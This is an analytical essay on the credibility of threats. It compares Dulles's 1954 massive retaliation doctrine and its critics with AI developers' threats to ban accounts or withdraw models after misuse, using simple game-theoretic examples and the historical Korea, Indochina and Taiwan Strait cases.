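# Massive retaliation and AI developers' threats to punish misuse: when a threat is too costly to carry out

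## What makes a threat believable

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other party expect to lose more from it than they gain. States use armies for this, and companies use contracts and the power to cut off a customer. Deterrence works badly when the punishment would hurt the punisher as much as the offender. The best-known case dates from January 1954, when US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced the policy now called massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer even local aggression with a far larger response, chiefly nuclear. Critics doubted that anyone would believe the threat over a small provocation. AI developers now make similar threats, on a much smaller scale, when they say they will shut down a system if people misuse it.

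Suppose an army seizes a few villages in a small country whose protector has threatened to answer such attacks with nuclear weapons. The protector can expect nuclear weapons in return if it carries out the threat, but loses some villages and some face if it backs down. The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, that "many territories are just not worth a war". He wrote that nobody supposed Churchill had sat up all night calculating whether to resist before he vowed to fight on the beaches. Going to war over an attack on Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy, and an enemy may hope that policy will change.

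A developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model and controls access to it, is in the protector's position when it threatens to shut its model down if people use it for serious harm. A misuse event is a harmful use of the model that breaks the developer's rules or the law. Carrying out the threat after such an event means withdrawal, which is taking a released model out of service for all its users, temporarily or permanently. Sales stop. Customers who did nothing wrong lose a tool they had built their own products on, and some of them move to a competitor. The misuser also loses the model but may find another the same day.

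The developer has milder choices. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, sorted the options into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, limits on what it can do, bans on certain applications, and full shutdown. An account ban is at the mild end because it ends one user's or customer's access while the model stays in service for others. The researchers expected reputational, financial and legal risks to deter developers from full shutdown, along with the fear that competitors would overtake whichever company pulled its model first. These options apply only to models that people reach through the developer's own interface, because a developer can withdraw almost nothing once it has published a model for anyone to download.

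A threat is credible when the other party believes the threatener will carry it out, usually because doing so would be the threatener's better choice when the time comes. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described the opposite kind, a threat to do something the threatener would have no incentive to do either before the event or after it. His examples were massive retaliation against small encroachments, bumping a car that does not yield the right of way, and calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour.

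### A game with one user and one developer

A simple game illustrates the difficulty precisely. The user moves first and either misuses the model or refrains. The developer sees what the user did and, after misuse, either withdraws the model or keeps it running. The numbers are invented and represent only how much each side cares about an outcome. The user gains 4 from misuse but would lose 10 if the model were withdrawn. The developer would lose 100 from withdrawal through lost sales, broken contracts and customers who never return. It would also gain 30, because withdrawal would stop further harm, please regulators and help deter future misuse. The harm already done doesn't affect the developer's choice, because withdrawal can't undo it.

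| What happens | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The user refrains | 0 | 0 |
| The user misuses the model, the developer keeps it running | 4 | 0 |
| The user misuses the model, the developer withdraws it | 4 − 10 = −6 | 30 − 100 = −70 |

Backward induction solves such a game by finding the best choice at the last move, treating it as settled, and repeating this for each earlier move until the first. Slantchev (2014), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes on national security strategy, describes it as looking forward and reasoning backward. After misuse, the developer would get −70 from punishing the user and 0 from keeping the model running, so it keeps the model running. The user can work this out beforehand and therefore chooses between refraining, which yields 0, and misuse without punishment, which yields 4. The user chooses misuse.

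A threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium even if the developer would not carry it out. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of each player's strategy in which every player does as well as possible, given what the others will do. Suppose the user plans to refrain from misuse, and the developer plans to withdraw the model if misuse occurs. The user cannot gain by changing plans, since misuse would now bring −6. The developer cannot gain either, because it never has to act. These plans meet the definition only because it does not require that the developer would actually withdraw the model after misuse.

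Reinhard Selten, a German economist, proposed a stricter test in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that starts at one player's move and contains everything that could follow. Selten required the players' plans to be an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the developer's case, the subgame after misuse contains a single decision, and punishing, with a payoff of −70, is the worse choice, so the equilibrium that relies on the threat fails. In the equilibrium that passes, the user misuses the model and the developer does nothing. Selten first called such equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he renamed them "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a more demanding idea. The older idea is enough for a game this simple, in which each player sees every earlier move. Selten shared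 the 1994 economics prize with Nash and John Harsanyi, and in his *Award ceremony speech* Mäler called the threats that Selten had excluded empty, because the player has no interest in carrying them out.

The idea came partly from the debate over deterrence. According to Myerson, Selten observed in 1964 that Schelling had asked how people can commit themselves to threats and promises, a problem that the game theory of the time had assumed away. A year later, Selten had a test for whether a threat is believable.

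Slantchev analyzes a quarrel between two states. A challenger may escalate, the defender may then resist or give in, and if the defender resists, the challenger must attack or back down. The challenger loses 10 if it backs down. A weak challenger would lose 12 in a war, so it would back down. The defender foresees this and would resist, so the challenger, expecting resistance, never escalates. A tough challenger would lose only 1 in a war, so it would attack. The defender would lose 15 by fighting but only 10 by giving in, so it gives in and the challenger gets its way. Disturbingly, as Slantchev points out, the games with the weak and tough challengers have the same three Nash equilibria (leaving aside plans that involve chance), so Nash's definition alone can't distinguish a bluff from a real threat.

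### Willingness and weight

It follows that a believable threat must meet two conditions. The first is that the threatener must be willing to act after the offence, which requires the benefit of acting to exceed the cost. The developer does not meet this condition, because withdrawal would bring it a benefit of 30 at a cost of 100. If the cost were only 20, the same announcement would be credible and the user would refrain from misuse.

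*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same question to countries that have agreed to pause AI development. A country that discovers a breach cannot recover the money it spent on monitoring, so its threat to resume development is credible only if it would then prefer a contested race to continued waiting.

The other condition is that the chance of punishment, multiplied by the loss, must exceed the gain from the offence. A user who stands to gain 4 and lose 10 will refrain only if the chance of losing access to the model is above 0.4. That chance is the chance that the developer notices the misuse multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If users were certain that the developer would act, it would need to notice only a little over 40% of misuse.

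Enormous threats are attractive because the larger the threatened loss, the less detection the threatener needs. Schelling noted that nobody has to carry out a threat that works, so a threat is too large only if its size makes people disbelieve it. His example was expensive imprisonment for overtime parking. For a developer, though, larger threats are harder to believe, because the step that would hurt users most would also hurt the developer most.

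Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, corrects the weight condition in a way that matters especially for withdrawal. Deterrence depends on the difference between the chance of punishment after an offence and the chance of the same punishment without one. Withdrawal affects everybody, so a user who expects other people to misuse the model may lose it however well he behaves. Suppose he values access at 10, would gain 4 from misuse, and puts the chance of withdrawal at 0.5 if he misuses the model and 0.3 if he does not. Restraint lowers that chance by only 0.2, which is worth 2 to him, so he misuses the model even though a 0.5 chance of losing it is an expected loss of 5.

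### The same game with an account ban

The developer could instead threaten to ban the user's account. A ban would cost the developer 1, for the lost subscription and staff time, and bring it a benefit of 3. The user would lose 5. After misuse, the developer gains 2 by banning the account and nothing by leaving it open, so it bans the account, and the user knows that it will. The threat passes Selten's test, and the developer doesn't have to show resolve to make it believable.

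The trouble with a ban is that it is a light punishment. If a user loses 5 from a ban and gains 4 from misuse, five times the chance of punishment must exceed 4, so the ban deters only if the developer detects more than 80% of misuse. By Myerson's reasoning, wrongful bans raise this threshold. If the developer also bans 5% of the users who behave, it must catch more than 85% of those who do not. Evasion can make the threshold impossible to meet. If a banned user can easily open another account, and so loses only 3, even certain detection fails to deter misuse worth 4. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to get round a ban by using a different account, but that rule helps only so far as the company can recognise the returning user.

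Real developers plainly meet the willingness condition for bans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The total number of bans is a poor guide to how much weight the threat carries. It covers more than misuse, since Anthropic's help page *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. It also means little without the number of misusers who escaped a ban, which Anthropic does not give and perhaps could not.

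### How a commitment changes the numbers

A commitment is a public statement of what one will do under stated conditions, and it binds only as far as breaking it is impossible or would hurt whoever made it. Announcing a withdrawal policy, however firmly, does not change any number in the table, so the threat becomes believable only if something else changes those numbers.

Schelling gives the example of a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so he has no reason to believe the man when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. The man then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now gain him $3,000 on the house and lose him $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse. He can convince the seller of this by showing him the contract. The developer could bind itself in the same way.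 Withdrawal leaves it 70 worse off than doing nothing, so a penalty of more than 70 for failing to withdraw would make withdrawal its better choice.

Schelling himself pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the bet works only if that person is hard to reach or has his own reasons to refuse. A commitment can also fail if its wording leaves the threatener room for judgment, because once the offence has happened, neither side wants the punishment and both have an interest in using that room. Reputation, or a risk that nobody fully controls, can sometimes commit the threatener as the bet does, but a bare statement cannot.

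### Who hears the statement

Misusers are only one audience for what a developer says about misuse, and often not the main one. Anthropic does address them in its usage policy, where it says it may warn users it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. The word "may" leaves the company all the discretion that Schelling advised threateners to give up. This does little to weaken the threat when users can see that the company would lose nothing by carrying it out. But a threat to withdraw a model would lose almost all its credibility if it used the same word.

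Ordinary customers that run on the model, such as hospitals and software firms, take a threat of withdrawal as a sign that their supply is unreliable, which gives them a reason to keep a second supplier. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to include a right to restrict access in their contracts and to arrange fallback systems in advance for the customers who would suffer most. These steps also make withdrawal less damaging, and so make the threat easier to believe.

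Regulators and the public want assurance about the developer's own conduct. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups under product safety, system security and public trust. Developers' longer documents on how they will manage catastrophic risks, often called frontier safety frameworks, have a similar readership. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them and listed regulators, investors, civil society groups and businesses that build on the models among those who could use such an assessment.

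Rival developers also read these documents. If a company pledges to stop under certain conditions, its rivals learn when it might leave the market to them. The pledge can also serve as an offer to hold back if rivals do the same. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that standards could fall together as a result.

One audience's belief in a threat is weak evidence that another audience believes it. Myerson notes that a state cannot expect its adversaries to give an honest public opinion of its threats, so the public judgments come from allies and neutral observers, and these are useful only if they match what the adversaries privately think. People who misuse AI models are at least as unlikely to say honestly in public what they think of a developer's threats. When a regulator or journalist calls a developer's pledge convincing,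 that does not show whether someone planning a fraud believes it.

### A threat against others and a promise that binds oneself

A threat is meant to change what someone else does and has succeeded if the threatener never carries it out, whereas a promise succeeds only if the speaker does what he promised. Schelling counted promises as commitments to the other party in a bargain, necessary whenever that party cannot control the final step. His example was the corporation's "right" to be sued, which benefits the corporation because nobody would lend it money otherwise.

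Promises, like threats, can lack credibility. In another of Slantchev's games, two states decide in turn whether to escalate a crisis. The second state would like to promise not to escalate if the first does not, but this promise is not credible because, if the first state holds back, the second gets a payoff of 1 from escalating and 0 from restraint.

A pledge to withdraw a model is usually a promise of this self-binding kind, though people often read it as a threat. Under the typical safety framework, the developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities, and if the model has them and the safeguards fall short, the company is supposed to pause development or withdraw the model. An individual user cannot prevent that by behaving well. The pledge makes sense as a promise to the public, but as a threat it would look absurd, because it would punish millions of customers for the conduct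 of a few criminals who can go elsewhere. If it is a promise, the misuser's gain of 4 and loss of 10 no longer matter, but the developer's figures of 30 and 100 still do. Withdrawal will be as unattractive when the time comes as it was in the game, so the people counting on the pledge will need some way to make the company keep it.

At present, little binds AI developers to carry out their threats. Stelling and colleagues report that a California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework but leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Most of the twelve companies attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as serious as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider withdrawing its model can keep that promise without withdrawing it.

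## Dulles's speech of January 1954 and its critics

On January 12, 1954, a year into Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, Dulles addressed the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy institute in New York. Much of his speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, was about money. He said American security efforts at home and abroad had been costing over $50 billion a year, with projected budget deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954, and taxes were close to wartime levels. He thought the Soviet leaders wanted this financial strain, and he quoted Lenin's hope that the Soviets' enemies would overstretch themselves into "practical bankruptcy". The Eisenhower administration wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost".

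The savings depended on the United States, rather than its enemy, choosing where and how to fight. A country that promises to meet every attack where it happens must prepare for every place and method an enemy could pick. Dulles listed the Arctic and the tropics, Asia, the Near East and Europe, by sea, land and air, with old weapons and new. An enemy with more soldiers would naturally choose a war fought mainly by soldiers. If the United States kept the choice of reply for itself, it could buy the forces that suited it and go without many of the others. One bomber fleet could back a threat against attacks in ten places that would otherwise each need a garrison. The president and his advisers had therefore made a "basic decision", Dulles said, to depend mainly on a great capacity to retaliate instantly, "by means and at places of our choosing".

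He compared this to the way people in a town lock their doors but don't post an armed guard in every home, because they rely on a community security system that punishes thieves well enough to deter most of them. Dulles had used the comparison before, while campaigning for Eisenhower. According to *Deterrence*, an encyclopedia article from American Foreign Relations, he said then that aggressors should expect to "lose in punishment more than they can gain by aggression". That is the weight condition from the game between the user and the developer. Dulles left out the other condition, willingness, and the police comparison makes the omission easy to miss, because police can arrest a burglar with little effort and no risk that he will bomb the town in return.

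The speech was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Dulles said that "massive retaliatory power" must reinforce local defenses and that local defense "will always be important", but he never used the phrase "massive retaliation". Nor did he name nuclear weapons. He used the word "atomic" only when praising Eisenhower's proposal for the peaceful use of atomic energy, though most listeners must have understood that a strategic air force would carry nuclear weapons. His warnings were conditional. If the Communists attacked again in Korea, the response "would not necessarily be confined to Korea", and open Chinese aggression in Indochina would have grave consequences that "might not" be limited to Indochina. He also claimed no "magic formula" against Communist success and expected setbacks at some times and places.

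Journalists supplied the labels for the new policy. TIME's *Massive Retaliatory Power*, an approving report published a week later, took its headline from Dulles's speech, which it called the clearest interpretation yet of the policy. By March many people were calling the policy "instant retaliation", which was further from Dulles's words than TIME's headline had been.

### The policy behind the speech

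The National Security Council (1953), the president's committee of senior officials for defense and foreign policy, had settled the policy in a secret paper, NSC 162/2, which Eisenhower approved on October 30, about ten weeks before Dulles's speech. The defense program that followed relied more on nuclear air power and reduced land and naval forces. It became known as the New Look.

The policy came out of a review that Eisenhower ordered soon after he took office. Barlow (1972), in *Massive Retaliation*, a monograph from the US Army War College, describes the three options Eisenhower allowed his advisers to consider. The United States could continue containment, the Truman administration's policy of resisting Soviet expansion wherever it occurred, which required large ground forces. It could draw a line and rely on nuclear weapons to deter anyone from crossing it. Or it could try to roll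 back Soviet power by supporting revolts inside the Soviet sphere. The National Security Council's planners recommended containment, modified by drawing a line.

NSC 162/2 said that American security required a strong military posture, with emphasis on the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage", and American and allied forces ready to mount an initial defense against an attack and hold vital areas. It was blunter about nuclear weapons than Dulles would be in public, stating that if fighting broke out, the United States would consider them "as available for use as other munitions". The next paragraph barred officials from making this policy public until the council had considered the matter further.

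Even government officials disagreed about what that sentence meant. Walter Bedell Smith, Dulles's under secretary, explained the State Department's reading in a *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953). The department took the sentence mainly as permission for the military to plan on having nuclear weapons, not as a decision to use them in any war that broke out. In a limited conflict, the president would first have to consider whether using them would widen the fighting, lose the support of allies or make an enemy nuclear attack more likely. Smith thought the decision to use them would be virtually automatic in a few cases, such as an "atomic Pearl Harbor". He wanted the president to decide the rest one at a time.

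NSC 162/2, which was secret, also contained many of the arguments that critics would soon make in public. It warned that as general war grew more devastating for both sides, the threat of it "becomes less available as a sanction against local aggression". It foresaw a stalemate once each side had plenty of atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. It also noted that fear of general war was widespread among the allies, and that American bombers would need bases on allied soil, in most cases with the host's consent. Dulles was therefore announcing a threat that his own government expected to weaken. But officials believed that Soviet aircraft, though already able to do serious damage, could reach the United States only on one-way missions. An exchange would have been very unequal for the time being, and the policy made most sense in those years.

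The paper also casts doubt on one of Dulles's figures. The National Security Council put the deficit for the 1953 fiscal year at $9.4 billion, close to what Dulles said, but estimated only $3.8 billion for 1954, about a third of his $11 billion. Truman's last budget had projected a 1954 deficit of $9.9 billion, according to Barlow, and Eisenhower's officials had since cut spending. Dulles was probably describing what the old plans would have cost. The council did expect large deficits in 1955 and 1956 as taxes lapsed, but Dulles presented the budget pressure at its most alarming.

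### The case against the threat

Hans J. Morgenthau, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote one of the first full replies. The online archive Teaching American History attributes *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954) to him. The text is probably an abridgment of his article "Will It Deter Aggression?", which Miyashita's bibliography of Morgenthau lists in *The New Republic* of March 29, 1954. Dean Acheson, Truman's last secretary of state, attacked the policy in *The New York Times Magazine* at about the same time. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, and William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, followed in the autumn.

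Kaufmann's paper, "The Requirements of Deterrence", became the best-known statement of the case against the threat. He argued that the opponent has to believe that the threatener has the means to act, would accept the consequences of acting, and intends to act. No one disputed that the United States had the means. To judge its willingness and intent, Soviet and Chinese leaders could look at what it had done in similar situations, what its officials were saying, and what the American and allied publics would tolerate. The United States had fought in Korea for three years without using nuclear weapons. Kaufmann concluded that these leaders would probably not believe the threat over a local attack. If they then tested it, the United States would have to start a nuclear war or back down publicly.

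This argument rests mainly on the disproportion between offense and punishment. Acheson thought the United States and its allies could bear only a limited war, like the one in Korea. Morgenthau argued that the United States had been able to respond to a local attack by doing nothing, resisting on the spot, or striking at the source with atomic bombs. By spending less on the forces for local resistance, it was reducing its ability to resist on the spot and leaving itself with the other two choices.

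Kaufmann expected an opponent to conclude that the Americans would do nothing, whereas Morgenthau feared that they would use the bomb, because a government with no other means is more tempted to use it. If Morgenthau was right about the temptation, cutting the army made the threat somewhat more believable by leaving fewer other ways to respond. But the Americans could still do nothing, which was far less dangerous whenever the territory at stake was small. The cuts therefore strengthened the threat only in places Americans could not bear to lose, where it was already fairly strong.

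Morgenthau wrote that atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly of atomic weapons, or at least a vast superiority in them. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953. When an opponent can "retaliate against the retaliation", as Morgenthau put it, the country making the threat must weigh the possible loss of its own cities. In the developer's game, this is like raising the cost of withdrawal from 20 to 100. Brodie argued that unlimited weapons made it more important to keep wars limited, and that a country hoping to avoid total war had to be ready to fight smaller wars.

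Morgenthau also pointed out that an attacker might care more about the prize than the defender did. He could imagine the Soviet Union taking local military action in Central Europe, despite the risk of atomic war, because it thought its vital interests were at stake. A threat that would deter a government from an action it considers optional may not deter one that thinks it has no choice.

America's allies were closer to the Soviet armies, and many feared that American policy in Asia would drag Europe into a general war. When Congress and the allies asked who would decide on instant retaliation, Morgenthau reported, officials assured them that their "consent and acquiescence" was necessary. This reassurance was sensible, but it made the threat less believable. A reply that needs several governments to agree is unlikely to be instant, and an opponent may hope that one of them will refuse.

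Together, these points suggest that an opponent could win without provoking the punishment if it took a little at a time, never enough at once to be worth a nuclear war. People call this salami tactics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a protector values each of twenty districts at 6 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war that saved whatever it still held. The twenty districts together are worth 120, so the protector would fight rather than lose them all at once. If the opponent takes one district and seems likely to stop there, the protector lets it go, because 6 is less than 100. After four such losses, the remaining sixteen districts are worth 96, and even saving all of them no longer justifies the war.

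In this example, a protector who sees the first district as the start of a series has 120 at stake, so a threat to fight over it makes sense. Salami tactics therefore work best when each step looks like the final one. The opponent also gains if the protector is the one who has to start the war, as Henry Kissinger, then a young scholar of strategy, argued in *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age* (1956). He wrote that it "makes all the difference" which side has to start a thermonuclear war, and that with a flexible enough range of weapons the Soviet Union could create situations from which the United States could escape only by starting one.

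In *The Function of Massive Retaliation*, a master's thesis, the US naval officer Wallace blames the threat's weakness partly on the government's failure to set the level of provocation that would trigger retaliation. He argues that an enemy must know that level beforehand, but doubts that anyone could have set it before a particular crisis. Publishing a precise line would not have solved the problem, because an opponent would have known it could safely do anything short of that line. Without a line, an opponent must guess what is safe, and it will usually be right to guess that a small step is.

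The threat could not deter everything the United States wanted to prevent. Morgenthau thought revolution in Asia, Africa, Western Europe and Latin America was a more immediate danger than open attack. He argued that Moscow exploited these revolutions but had not created them, and that bombing Moscow or Peking was no answer to a Communist revolution in Italy. The Spectator (1954), a British weekly, wrote on March 19 that neither side expected a world war soon. It said this belief had allowed Washington to announce instant retaliation without setting off a world war, but had also allowed the Russian and Chinese governments to go on supplying small wars.

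Finally, Morgenthau counted at least 15 references in Dulles's speech of about 3,500 words to the cost of the alternatives and the cheapness of the new policy. He replied that a Korean War, even one fought forever, would be cheaper than an atomic war. That is true but does not fully answer Dulles, because a threat that works costs only the upkeep of the bombers. The saving disappears if the threat fails, so Dulles's argument depended on whether an opponent would believe the threat.

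### Dulles explains himself

Officials spent the late winter explaining what Dulles had meant, and Morgenthau listed the results. Vice President Richard Nixon defended the speech, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson minimized it. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his colleagues set out to explain it and "ended by explaining it away". Eisenhower said the doctrine was not new, while Dulles maintained that it was new, though in a more modest form. Ten weeks after the speech, TIME's *The New Focus* (1954) described a "confused discussion about what he meant" that had spread across the country.

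Eisenhower also tried to ease tensions. At a press conference early in the year, a reporter asked whether he agreed with Wilson that the United States was doing 90% of the world's "atomic bomb rattling". Eisenhower said he didn't make such generalizations, and that he deplored any spread of "hysterical fear".

In March, Dulles spent 40 minutes of his regular press conference on the subject. "In no place did I say we would retaliate instantly," he told reporters, according to TIME's *Emphasis on Capacity*. He said the United States might do so if conditions called for it, but the essential thing was to have the capacity. He went further in "Policy for Security and Peace", an article in the April issue of *Foreign Affairs*, writing that massive nuclear retaliation was not the most useful response in every circumstance and that the free world needed the means to respond in various ways. He still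 would not tell an aggressor in advance how far the response would go, only that the aggressor would not be the one to choose.

Dulles was right that his January speech had claimed a capacity to retaliate and the freedom to choose how, without promising retaliation for every attack. The secret record supports him, since Smith had told Eisenhower that the use of nuclear weapons should remain a case-by-case decision. Barlow, defending the policy in 1972, found ten main points in the speech, among them local defense, flexibility and a strategic reserve, and traced most of them to Truman's strategy. He called the result a sophisticated blend of diplomacy and selective response. Some critics attacked an automatic nuclear reply to every border incident, which Dulles had never proposed.

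This defense does not answer the main objection. Kaufmann accepted that the United States had the capacity to retaliate but doubted that it was willing to. In March Dulles offered more assurance about capacity, and keeping the choice open does not show that the United States would go to war rather than accept a small loss. The doubt matters little in a case like Smith's atomic Pearl Harbor, where everyone can see what the president would do. But when only a few villages are at stake, an opponent who hears that the response will depend on the circumstances can infer that massive retaliation is unlikely.

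The clarifications helped with other audiences. Allies learned that Washington did not intend to turn every skirmish into a world war, and Congress learned that it would be consulted. Dulles also no longer seemed to be threatening something absurd, which may have made his threat to retaliate for a major attack on Europe more credible. His promise of various responses could have made the threat credible for small attacks too, because a government might really carry out a limited reply, but limited replies required soldiers and ships. Morgenthau noted that while officials softened their words, the administration was eliminating three active Army divisions and cutting naval personnel by 100,000. These cuts gave an opponent reason to believe the budget rather than the article.

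None of this shows what the Soviet leaders believed. NSC 162/2 assumed that fear of an atomic reaction was still keeping the Soviet Union from local aggression, and the critics had no better access to the Kremlin than the administration did.

The administration came to accept part of the critics' view, but in secret. In January 1955 it replaced NSC 162/2 with a new policy paper, NSC 5501. NSC 5501 stated that the United States must never have to choose between leaving a local attack unanswered and using force in a way that its own people or allies thought would risk nuclear devastation. It added that if the United States did have to choose between accepting Communist aggression and risking general war, it must be prepared to risk war.

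## What happened when the threat was tested, 1954 to 1961

Dulles believed that nuclear threats had already worked before his January 1954 speech. In it, he said that the fighting in Korea had stopped because the enemy feared it would spread beyond the limits they had chosen. Two years later, in an interview with *Life* magazine, he claimed that threats of atomic attack had brought China to terms in Korea, that two aircraft carriers with atomic weapons had kept Chinese troops out of Indochina, and that similar threats had "finally stopped them in Formosa" (Taiwan). Historians can now check these claims against American, Soviet and Chinese documents.

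### The Korean armistice

A basic difficulty with the Korean claim is that nobody has shown that China received a nuclear threat in 1953. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) lists the case under "no nuclear threat" because none of the ways Washington supposedly delivered one stands up to scrutiny. Eisenhower did prepare to use atomic weapons if China refused his terms, but those preparations could not have frightened China if it didn't know about them.

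China had also wanted an armistice for a long time. Kulacki (2020), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait*, argues against any American first use of nuclear weapons and relies heavily on Soviet and Chinese documents collected by the historian Shen Zhihua. He reports that China's leaders had judged the war a stalemate by May 1951 and had decided to negotiate while they fought. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, was anxious to settle because American bombing was killing so many civilians. Mao Zedong replied in a July 1952 cable that accepting America's terms under such pressure would only "inflate its ambitions".

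That cable cannot explain why Mao settled a year later. Stalin died on March 5, 1953, and within two weeks his successors had resolved to end the war. On March 30 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, gave way on the main obstacle, the return of prisoners who did not want to go home. Dulles said he had sent his warning through India's prime minister, whom he met in May. A general fear of a wider war may have influenced Beijing, but the threat Dulles described came too late to explain Zhou's concession.

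### Indochina, 1954

Within weeks of the speech, the Viet Minh, the communist-led army fighting French rule in Vietnam, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Dulles's January warning covered only open Chinese aggression. China did not send its armies, but it helped the Viet Minh win by sending supplies and, the CIA estimated, about 2,000 advisers.

Eisenhower told the National Security Council on April 6 that there was "no possibility whatever" of the United States intervening alone, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 192d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954). Congressional leaders had told Dulles they would support intervention only as part of a coalition that included the British Commonwealth, and only if France hastened independence for its colonies and kept its troops in the war. Britain was unwilling to join.

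Officials did consider using the bomb. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*, an Army study in March found that atomic weapons could relieve the garrison, but the Army's chief of staff ordered the study shelved. At the end of April the council's planners asked whether one "new weapon" dropped on the Viet Minh reserves would be decisive, and whether the United States could lend one to France. Some of them thought that holding back would encourage China, because it would conclude that the Americans were afraid to use their great advantage.

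*Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs* (Cutler, 1954) records that Eisenhower and Nixon both disagreed the next morning. They doubted that an atomic weapon would be effective in the jungle and preferred ordinary bombs and napalm, though they were open to giving the French a few atomic weapons. They thought the public warning to China was "the important deterrent", whatever the United States did in Vietnam. The garrison fell on May 7, and in July the Geneva conference divided Vietnam.

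Dulles had warned China against sending its army into Indochina. China never did, but it had little reason to, since the Viet Minh were winning without Chinese divisions. Eisenhower doubted that the threat would deter China everywhere. At a meeting on April 29, 1954, Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid program, argued that fear of an all-out attack would keep China from renewing the Korean War. Eisenhower insisted that China would move against Korea if the United States fought alone in Indochina, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

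### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which had fled to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, still held several groups of small islands close to the mainland. On September 3, 1954, Communist artillery began shelling one of them, Quemoy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Taiwan could be defended without these islands. According to a paper in Dulles's files, which the State Department later published, a commitment to defend Quemoy would strain American alliances in Europe and the Pacific and would probably lead the United States to use atomic weapons first.

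In January 1955 Chinese forces attacked the Dachen islands, farther north. Eisenhower chose not to fight for them. He pressed Chiang to evacuate and in return privately promised to defend Quemoy and Matsu, another island group. China had taken a small piece of territory without provoking retaliation, much as the critics of 1954 had predicted.

The threats over the remaining islands were much more explicit. In March Dulles spoke on the radio about powerful new precision weapons, and Nixon said in Chicago that tactical atomic explosives "are now conventional". Eisenhower compared such weapons to bullets. He had also just approved restoring the sentence from NSC 162/2 that treated nuclear weapons like other munitions.

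In private, Dulles worried whether the government could carry out these threats. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records him telling colleagues on March 10 that there was at least an even chance of having to fight. He wanted "a better public climate" for atomic weapons, because hostile opinion might otherwise prevent their use. Admiral Radford said that the armed forces had planned on using them and had too few air bases to attack China effectively without them. Morgenthau had warned that cutting conventional forces would leave Washington in this position. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1955) records Dulles remarking on March 28 that his department did not know the Joint Chiefs' war plans for China, though he assumed they were atomic. In early April he drafted a paper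 warning that fallout might reach the people of Quemoy and even Taiwan, whom the strikes were supposed to protect.

China shelled Quemoy six times in March, more often than before. In April Zhou offered to negotiate, and the crisis eased. Dulles thought the threats had worked. But on March 5, a few days before Dulles's broadcast, Mao had written to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that preparations to take Quemoy and Matsu would need three to four years, and that even then an attack would depend on where American forces were. He would not attack Taiwan while they remained. Meanwhile he wanted to keep the situation tense, because tension pushed Washington toward negotiations. Kulacki concludes that the nuclear threats deterred nothing, since China had planned no attack, and that they helped Mao by frightening America's allies.

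The dates support Kulacki about the March threats. But Mao's letter shows that American forces were deterring an attack on Taiwan. Kulacki credits their conventional strength, yet the fleet off the Chinese coast included a carrier with nuclear bombs, and Mao did not say which weapons worried him. He also had reason to sound cautious, because he was writing to a nervous ally. The threats may have done lasting harm, since earlier ones during the Korean War had already encouraged Chinese interest in a bomb. Mao approved a nuclear weapons program in January 1955.

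On August 23, 1958, China began a much heavier bombardment to cut off the islands. Chiang had stationed more than 100,000 troops there against American advice, and some of Eisenhower's officials thought he had done so to force the United States to fight. The Joint Chiefs proposed to begin by dropping small atomic bombs on five coastal airfields. If China persisted, they expected to strike as far north as Shanghai, and thought the Communists might then use nuclear weapons against Taiwan and Okinawa.

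Eisenhower first insisted that any decision to use atomic weapons come back to him. On August 29 he and his advisers removed atomic strikes from the orders. The US Navy helped the Nationalists get supplies through to Quemoy, the blockade failed, and China announced a ceasefire in October.

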